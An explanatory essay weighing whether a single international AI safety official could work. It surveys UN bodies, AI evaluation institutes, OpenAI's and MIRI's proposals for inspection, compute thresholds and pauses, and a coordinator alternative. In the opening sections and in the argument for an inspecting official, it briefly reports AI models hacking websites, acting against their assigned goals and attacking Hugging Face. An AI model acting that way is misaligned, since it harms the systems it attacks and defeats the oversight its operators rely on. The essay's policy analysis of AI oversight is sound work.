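# A Global AI Safety Czar: What One International Official Would Need to Do, and Whether the Post Could Work

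## What the job would involve, and who does parts of it now

A global AI safety czar would be a single international official accountable for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) across borders and for steering the technology toward beneficial use. No such post exists. As of December 2026, governments, companies, standards organisations and several United Nations bodies each do part of this work, but none is accountable for all of it. Scholars of international relations call this kind of arrangement, in which international bodies overlap and none is in charge, a regime complex.

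Political interest in that gap has grown quickly. Three leaders brought up AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2017, and 135 did so in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the figure for 2025 was close to 50, and that concern had risen after incidents in which AI models hacked into websites and acted against their assigned goals. Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies in the United States and China build. Gill thinks this focus is too narrow, because harm can start wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. Any state that wanted to create the post would have to decide early whether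 it covered frontier models, wider deployment of AI, or both, and write that into the official's mandate, the written statement of what the official may and must do.

The fullest official argument for handling any of this internationally is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. AI's inputs, from minerals to training data, come from all over the world, and companies deploy general-purpose systems across borders. The experts concluded that no state or group of states could control the technology alone. They also counted which countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Group of Seven's 2023 ministerial statement and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none, most of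 those in the global South. Signing is weak evidence of protection, since most of the seven texts are non-binding declarations.

### Four jobs behind one word

American politicians and journalists informally use "czar" for an official whom a president puts in charge of a problem that involves several departments. The word implies no fixed powers. Before Donald Trump took office, his team considered naming a White House AI czar to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's own use of AI, GZERO Media's *Trump wants a White House AI czar* reported. Jay Clayton, whom Trump now calls America's "AI czar", plans responses to threats from advanced AI, but only threats to the United States, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

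A global czar could hold any of four different jobs. An envoy speaks and listens on behalf of whoever made the appointment. Envoys can carry proposals between governments and bring company executives together, but they have authority only as long as the person or body that appointed them stays interested. A coordinator can convene meetings, publish, advise and try to keep separate organisations from duplicating or contradicting one another, but cannot give orders. The head of an agency runs a standing organisation with its own staff and budget, and has powers that depend on its mandate, which may cover only collecting statistics or may extend to sending inspectors into factories. A regulator has legal authority over companies and can demand their documents, fine them or keep their products off the market. So far, only national regulators have such authority over AI, meaning public bodies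 that hold it within one state or, as with the EU's AI Office, within the European Union.

An official's title is a poor guide to the job. Gill is formally a special envoy, but most of his duties are a coordinator's. It is more useful to classify the possible versions of the post by whether the official can compel anyone, and on that basis there are two. A czar could be a coordinator who works by persuasion, or an inspecting official with legal power to examine AI developers and to order or trigger restrictions. The inspecting official would combine an agency head's staff with part of a regulator's authority. An official who triggers restrictions might have no right to order a company to stop, but could make a formal finding that obliges governments to act.

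### Where the powers would come from

There is no world legislature, so international officials have only the powers that states agree to give them, usually by treaty. States that ratify the treaty accept duties, and may allow the official's staff to do work on their territory that otherwise only their own inspectors could do. A state that does not ratify it has no duties under it. The treaty normally sets up a board of member states, which approves the budget and makes the most important decisions, and a secretariat, the permanent staff whom the official leads. Secretariats can have considerable influence through what they draft and publish, but their reports do not bind governments. The UN Security Council is the main body that can go further. Under the UN Charter, which is also a treaty, its fifteen members can bind every UN member state when they find a threat to international peace,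 unless one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) casts a veto.

Treaties bind states, not companies. To inspect an AI laboratory, the official would need either the company's consent or a law, passed by the state where the laboratory operates, requiring the company to let inspectors in.

A coordinating post would be much easier to create than an inspecting one. The UN General Assembly could set up a coordinator's office with a single resolution, as it has done for digital technology, but it cannot use a resolution to force a state or a company to open its records. An inspecting official would need a treaty backed by national laws, or a Security Council decision that the United States and China, home to the leading developers, could each veto.

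The Council's peace and security mandate also limits its scope. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), complained in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that the mandate kept jobs, inequality and discrimination out of the Council's September 2026 meeting on the existential risks of AI. She reported that many members did not want the Council to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. Several years earlier, Ramos and the economist Mariana Mazzucato had asked who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI, and Ramos considers the question still open.

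### Six tasks

The czar's job would be to steer AI toward beneficial use, which means preventing serious harm and making sure the gains reach people who would otherwise miss them.

Preventing harm starts with knowing what developers are doing. Companies hold much of that information, including what a new model can do, what went wrong in testing and what they plan to train next. Outsiders can learn some of it through independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test a model, and through incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about serious AI failures or near misses. Both depend on access, which developers may grant voluntarily or a law may require.

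To judge whether a developer has behaved acceptably, an official would need common standards as well as facts. These would include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger agreed duties or meetings. The UN's advisory body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by the middle of 2024. But it found that those organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so two developers could each meet a safety standard while doing quite different things.

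The next task is verification, in which outsiders check that a state or company is doing what it promised. This demands more than evaluation does. An evaluator needs the model, but a verifier may also need to know that the model under test is the one the company is running and that no undeclared model exists. The advisory body wrote of AI governance in general that compliance "often rests on voluntarism".

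When a check or an incident reveals a danger, someone must raise the alarm, and needs the authority to do so without first asking the state or company concerned. Someone must then secure a response, such as a patch, a delayed release, a suspension, or help for a country under attack. The power to secure a response is the hardest to grant, because using it makes somebody lose money or advantage immediately. States can grant it directly, as an authority to order restrictions, or agree in advance that certain kinds of warning trigger certain duties. They can also set a market-access condition, which allows a product to be sold in a territory only if its maker meets stated requirements. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make market access conditional on companies accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety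 Framework*.

The remaining task is to spread the benefits of AI, through money, computing power and training for countries that lack them. The UN's advisory body treated this as part of the same problem as safety, reasoning that people who distrust AI or lack the means to use it will lose its advantages, which it called "missed uses". The task also matters politically, because a state with no frontier developer of its own has less to gain from inspections in California or Beijing than from a share in the technology, and it would have a vote on any UN version of the post.

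*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, starts from a similar premise, that dangerous capabilities create global externalities. These are costs that fall on people outside the country where the developer works. The paper suggests that international institutions could perform functions ranging from supporting access to frontier systems to setting safety standards. Giving all of these functions to one person, rather than to institutions, would need separate arguments.

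### The UN's envoy

Gill, an Indian national, comes closest to holding the post today. His full title is United Nations Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He took up this mandate on 1 January 2025 after three years as the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Member states had requested the change in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that all 193 of them adopted in 2024. On 24 December of that year the General Assembly decided to make the envoy's office permanent, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

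UN ODET's *Who we are* lists five duties for the new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET): advising UN leaders on technology trends, advocating digital cooperation, facilitating dialogue between governments and others, strengthening coordination inside the UN system, and supporting the Compact. None involves inspecting companies or giving orders to governments. The office also covers quantum computing and other new technologies. In 2024, the UN's advisory body had asked for a small office specifically for AI, close to the Secretary-General, to act as the "glue" between the other bodies it proposed. It had noted that many UN entities touch on AI but none covers it comprehensively.

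Gill told Goldberg he wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight", and he does not appear to want a commander's powers. He said countries would make different choices, rather than follow uniform global regulation, while sharing terminology, comparable evaluations and information about serious incidents. In November 2026, at the close of the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres, to whom Gill reports, asked governments to develop much the same kind of framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will inherit both the request and the envoy's office. Shortly before the summit, Hickok, Rotenberg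 and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is leaving at a critical moment for global AI governance and that the choice of his successor is critical.

### The panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly created two more UN bodies in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main product is an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, which may describe a danger but should not tell governments what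 to do about it. Governments also limited both bodies to the non-military domain.

At the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), on 1 July, Guterres called the panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also leads a separate scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Bengio is perhaps as close as the world has come to a single scientific voice on AI safety, but neither position gives him authority over anyone. The UN panel's task is to synthesise existing research, and its terms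 of reference give it no right to request a company's unpublished results.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the panel's political counterpart, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society groups attend. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, most UN member states attended. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

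The panel is supposed to supply evidence, and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, described their roles this way in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), just before the meeting. She then co-led the Dialogue's session on safe and secure AI with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and by September she was less satisfied. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), reported that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to one another. The panel had published its first assessment only five days before the Dialogue opened, which left delegations little time to use it. The two co-leads want a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the second Dialogue,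 in New York in May 2027.

Governments gave both bodies less than the advisory body had recommended. The experts had asked for a dialogue twice a year and a panel that would issue special reports whenever new risks emerged. They had also wanted governments to use the dialogue to share information voluntarily about significant AI incidents that overwhelmed a state's own agencies, but the General Assembly's list of subjects does not include incidents. The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. It adopted these terms without a vote, which probably helps to explain how modest they are, since they had to be acceptable to even the most reluctant government. Member states may decide whether to continue the two bodies when they review the Global Digital Compact at the session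 that begins in September 2027.

### The International Network

National institutes evaluate AI models, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links them. Ten members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. Members run joint tests, including tests of how models behave in different languages and of the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

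The network's early history shows how much such a body depends on its members' domestic politics. Its first chair, Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute, resigned after Trump's return to office, and the post was vacant until members elected Oliver Ilott of the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2025, as reported in THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. At the same meeting, the Americans proposed replacing "Safety" in the network's name with "Standards", and the British proposed "Security", each to match the new name of their own institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, and the present name contains none of the three words.

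Unlike the UN, the institutes have staff who can thoroughly test a frontier model. They get access mostly because developers agree to give it. A network chair can propose a joint test but cannot require a company to submit to one or a member institute to publish its findings.

### Who holds what

Outside these bodies, the UN has senior officials who can speak publicly but have little power to back up what they say. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). Governments had no obligation to act on his warning. A UN-supported network helps spread AI's benefits by building skills and capacity, and has 27 centres in five regions (WAM, 2026, *UN chief urges global AI safety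 framework as risks outpace safeguards*). The global fund that the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024 was still a proposal when Guterres spoke of it in November 2026.

Set against the six tasks, the existing arrangements cover this much:

| Task | Power it needs | Who holds a fragment in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what developers are doing | A right to documents, access to models and incident reports | Institutes in the International Network, mostly by agreement with developers; the UN scientific panel, from existing research |
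| Set common standards | Authority to adopt texts that states and companies will follow | International standards organisations; the International Network, for test methods; the Global Dialogue, for discussion only |
| Check compliance | A legal right to inspect, and staff able to judge what they find | National regulators, each in its own territory; no worldwide body |
| Raise the alarm | Standing to speak without the consent of the state or company concerned | The UN Secretary-General, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the panel's co-chairs |
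| Secure a response | Power to order a restriction, or an agreement that a warning triggers one | National governments; the Security Council, for threats to peace |
| Spread the benefits | Money, computing power, trained people | Gill's office; the UN-supported network of 27 centres |

A coordinator with a bigger budget and a clearer mandate could strengthen the existing work on standards, public warnings and benefits, where voluntary cooperation can achieve a lot. It achieves less in compliance and response, because the company or state that most needs checking is also the one most likely to refuse. Learning what developers are doing falls somewhere in between. Companies share a good deal voluntarily, but they choose what to share, and an official who relied on their goodwill would have trouble telling whether their account was complete.

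### Has anyone proposed the post?

As of early December 2026, no government or international organisation is on record as having proposed a global AI safety czar by that name. Current proposals are for institutions. In May, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supported a global governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, found a later, similar offer from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, inadequate and argued for an international AI agency. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer had in mind governments acting together to monitor AI and warn one another, although his phrase sounds the most like a job title.

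Anyone who proposes an international AI agency is also proposing that one official run it, whether or not they mention a director. The public and the press tend to hold an agency's director answerable for whatever the agency was supposed to prevent. The proposal also has to specify what the director may do without first asking the member states.

Opinion on the job divides into three camps. Those who favour an inspecting official think the dangers of frontier models are too great to leave to voluntary promises. The proposal closest to theirs is the call by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Those who favour a coordinator think governments will share information and agree on common tests only if the official cannot give them orders. Sceptics reject a single centre in either form.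 *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes expanding the distributed networks that already exist, and *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues for separate AI programmes inside the UN's existing agencies.

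## The case for an official who can inspect and halt

People who want an official with real power over AI developers often take nuclear inspection as their model, and some of them run AI companies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

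Under the 2023 proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model and how they secured it. Altman and his colleagues thought tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into law. Altman and his colleagues also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.

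They wanted the authority to stay out of most of AI. It would concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They did not want the authority to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

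OpenAI has returned to the idea several times in 2026, usually with less power for the body it proposes. In February Altman called again for "something like the IAEA" at a summit in India. Hours later his head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a loose network of national safety institutes that would gradually agree on standards among democracies, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. In May, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane floated a US-led body that would include China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared this body to the IAEA too, but thought governments could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with safety institutes elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body*. The Express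 Tribune listed its functions as safety benchmarks, information sharing and coordination of policy on risky deployments, so an official in charge of it would be a coordinator.

By the summer the pitch no longer included China. At the Group of Seven summit in June, OpenAI promoted a standards forum for democratic countries, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened to the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates national financial authorities (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). That access would give members a reason to comply, and would also benefit OpenAI, which sells the technology.

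OpenAI's strongest statement of the year came on 8 June, when Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. So OpenAI accepts that somebody may have to slow frontier development, but neither essay identifies who would give the order.

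### Draft treaties for a halt

The people who have worked out these powers in detail mostly want them used to stop AI development, at least for a time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in the United States, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress toward superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In their view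 nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system share human values, so an authority that licensed superintelligence would have no sound basis for approving it.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set the agreement's policy, adopt its budget and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General. The council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. The Director-General is the closest thing to an inspecting official in any of these proposals.

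Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They use the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Different people or rules would stop a run at different points:

| Situation | What the draft requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
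| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibition, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology | The treaty itself; the Technical Body for exceptions |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Written approval before it starts | US and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse |
| Approved run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour | A pause until the run is safe to continue | The Technical Body |
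| Urgent danger that the existing limits miss | An immediate change to the limits, for thirty days | The Director-General alone |

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Anyone holding more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. States would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds, because an undeclared cluster that small could do little harm before somebody found it. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

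That reasoning weakens over time, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and verify this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They dislike restricting research, and they acknowledge that the world would also forgo useful AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. On the risk of abuse, they respond that without a treaty, control over superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people. They also accept that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet.

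### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Governments have asked for much less. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement during the UN General Assembly, which the Finnish presidency published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
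2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

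The call gives no one the power to halt anything. The signatories call the testing mandatory, but they direct this demand at companies and name no authority that could compel them to comply. The institution in the third demand would call a meeting once a model had crossed a threshold, and states would decide there what to do. Scher and colleagues would think this too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as those who train the next one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

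Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch.

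Stubb and Støre differ a little on where the institution should sit. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label. Støre hoped the Group of Seven and the coming British presidency of the Group of 20 would take it up, since those groups are more focused than the UN. Their remarks appear in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report on the Politico interviews. Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has inspectors and a director general, but the text that Støre and Stubb signed provides for neither.

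Macron's Paris Call followed in November, signed by France, Finland, Norway, Canada, Bahrain, the Netherlands and ten AI companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut their systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that it was unclear how anyone would enforce these promises, and that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak.

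### The argument, step by step

Supporters of an inspecting official rely on four claims, and the case for the post needs all of them.

The case starts from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. Støre and Stubb launched their call after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Lehane wrote in September that failures of the most capable systems could reach far beyond the country that built them. This is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself require an international authority. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that the EU and the US government could already hold leading companies responsible by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking. He thought a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines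 in the billions would work sooner (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Ramos, the former OECD official, is more hopeful about speed, and points out in IPS Journal that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But that agency did not have to inspect private laboratories, and Spielkamp is probably right that a treaty with inspectors would take longer. His remedy, though, works only where a government is willing to prosecute its own leading companies.

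Supporters also claim that competitors cannot slow down alone. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main rivals, both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. Altman and Pachocki called the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Executives have an obvious interest in blaming the race rather than themselves, and Lehane writes that OpenAI has slowed or stopped development before when it could not make a system safe. A company can evidently accept some delay, but it is much less likely to hold back for a year while others overtake it. Scher and colleagues make the same point about countries. They estimate that a US pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese pause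 without global enforcement might last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. These are rough estimates, but the argument holds if the direction is right. It is an argument for a common limit on everyone, which governments could agree on without appointing an official to run it.

Once there is a common limit, someone has to check that everyone keeps to it. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that voluntary industry commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed the news from Reuters. The case for outside checking is strongest between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the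 other is hiding chips, so they would not rely on voluntary declarations. Their solution relies mainly on the two governments checking each other, rather than on a neutral official. American and Chinese inspectors would work in the same training facility, and each government would also use its own intelligence services to check the other. The Technical Body would coordinate this and share what it learned. An international inspectorate matters more to countries such as Kenya or Norway, which have no comparable means of checking for themselves.

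The remaining claim is that events can move too fast for a committee. If an AI system is already breaking into other organisations' computers, or a discovery suddenly makes small training runs dangerous, a body that must consult dozens of governments may not decide until the damage is done.

### Whether it takes a person

Fast-moving events show the need for a way to act quickly. This could be a single official, but it could also be a small panel or a rule that takes effect automatically.

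Most of the stopping in the MIRI draft requires no quick decision. A run above the upper limit is illegal, and a run between the two limits cannot begin until both inspectors have signed. When a run needs permission to start, a slow decision delays the developer but does not endanger the public. A board could handle that part of the system well.

Speed matters when work continues by default. Researchers might, for example, find a much more efficient way to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one such advance, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would immediately make the treaty's limits too loose. The council works by consensus, so changing the limits there would require both the United States and China to agree, and the discovery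 might well have come from a laboratory in one of them. The draft therefore lets the Director-General change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Speed is the best argument for giving power to a person, but there are other ways to get it. Governments could agree in advance that certain test results automatically suspend a training run. They could appoint three duty officers and let any two of them act, or let the technical staff's proposal take effect after 48 hours unless a majority of the board voted against it. A single official would add clear responsibility. Companies and governments would know whom to call, and afterwards everyone would know who had decided, which is harder when a panel has voted in private. A named person can also act against the wishes of a powerful member in a way that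 a board containing that member cannot.

That only works if the member cannot dismiss the official. Under the draft, the council's proactive decisions, presumably including a recall, need consensus, so neither Washington nor Beijing could remove the Director-General alone. Either could refuse to extend an emergency change, though. It is unclear whether either could also use its general veto over the Technical Body's decisions to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days were up. If so, the change would last only until one of them objected.

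The argument therefore supports an agency in which one named official may act alone for a few weeks and then has to persuade a board. It does not justify letting that official halt frontier development indefinitely on their own judgement, and none of these proposals would do so.

### A mandate for an inspecting official

None of these proposals contains a mandate for a global AI safety czar. Put together, they imply something like this:

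1. Registration. Each member state shall require anyone on its territory who holds AI chips above an agreed capacity to register them with the official, and to declare any training run above an agreed size before it starts.
2. Access. Each member state shall give the official's inspectors a legal right to enter registered sites and to examine models, code and training data there under supervision. Inspectors shall not remove data.
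3. Thresholds. The board shall set the thresholds of computation and capability that trigger duties under the treaty. The official may tighten a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change shall lapse after thirty days unless the board confirms it.
4. Suspension. The official may order a developer to pause a training run or a deployment for up to thirty days, and shall publish the reasons as far as security allows. The national regulator shall enforce the order. Only the board may extend it.
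5. Referral. If a developer or a state refuses access or ignores an order, the official shall report this to all member states, and may bring it to the UN Security Council without asking the board.
6. Appeal. The developer or its government may appeal to an independent panel, which shall rule within ten days. The order shall stand until the panel has ruled.

The access clause comes from the MIRI draft, and it would also give independent evaluators the access that the Finnish-Norwegian signatories want them to have. The fourth clause combines two sources. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 could restrict deployment, while the MIRI draft allows only a pause in training, with no fixed end. A fixed limit makes the power easier for states to accept, but a developer could wait for it to expire if the board then failed to agree. If a state refused to comply, the official could do no more than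 refer the case. Scher and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, which would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

The appeal clause would probably be the hardest to negotiate. If an appeal suspended the order, every developer would appeal, and the power to halt would be useless in an emergency. If the order stayed in force during the appeal, a mistake could set a company back ten days against its rivals, or leave a hospital for ten days without a system it relies on. The official would need staff good enough to make such mistakes rare, and a panel willing to acknowledge the ones that happen.

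## The case for a coordinator who cannot command

A coordinator could start work within months, while an inspecting official would have to wait for a treaty. The better argument for a coordinator is that a developer whose model has nearly caused an accident has less reason to hide this from an official who only wants to warn others than from one who can impose a fine or a pause.

A coordinator would also leave room for countries to differ. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that cooperation should make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". One reason to allow differences is that an AI system can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel reported in November 2026 that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles.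 Inspectors working from one city would be poorly placed to find such faults, because testers have to speak the language. Many countries lack the staff to do this testing. Global Issues reported that Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

Guterres made the economic argument for common safety measures at a summit in India in February 2026. According to UN India, he said they would let regulators and businesses trust one another across borders. A developer could then test a model once, using a method many governments recognised, instead of repeating the tests in each market.

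When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, governments in the major jurisdictions responded within days, each under its own law. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal, which Just Security attributed to the lack of a coordinated international standard. A coordinator could have circulated such a standard quickly. But because xAI acted only where the law required it, the standard would probably have protected people only in countries that wrote it into law. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* identifies the same weakness in the current voluntary commitments and guidelines, which countries and companies may adopt or ignore. A coordinator therefore has most to offer where national regulators already have powers and want to use them consistently.

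### The issue manager

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist then at Yale, worked out a version of this post before frontier models existed. They were responding to what Marchant calls the pacing problem, the tendency of new technologies to develop faster than legislatures can regulate them. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), they proposed a governance coordinating committee for each major emerging technology. It would act as an "issue manager", tracking what agencies, companies, standards bodies and campaigners were doing, pointing out gaps and overlaps, bringing the parties together, and suggesting ways to fill the gaps. It would not write binding rules itself. They suggested trying the idea on AI and robotics or on synthetic biology, and later proposed an international committee for AI.

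The idea is attractive because it makes use of the many bodies that already exist. If an AI standards group has a good test for one kind of failure, the issue manager's job is to make sure regulators elsewhere know about it rather than write another. Marchant and Wallach acknowledged the difficulties, including who would pay for the committee, how it would gain a reputation as an honest broker, and why powerful organisations would listen to it. Their answer relies heavily on credibility, which an official can build only by doing the job for a while.

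### Bridgetown

Gill's office already does a little of this, and it tried to do more on 23 November 2026, when the UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. There, Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Under Guterres's proposal, according to allAfrica, governments would agree on safety precautions, test models in similar ways, and set clear standards and minimum rules on transparency. People independent of the developers would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and countries that lacked the means to do all this would get help.

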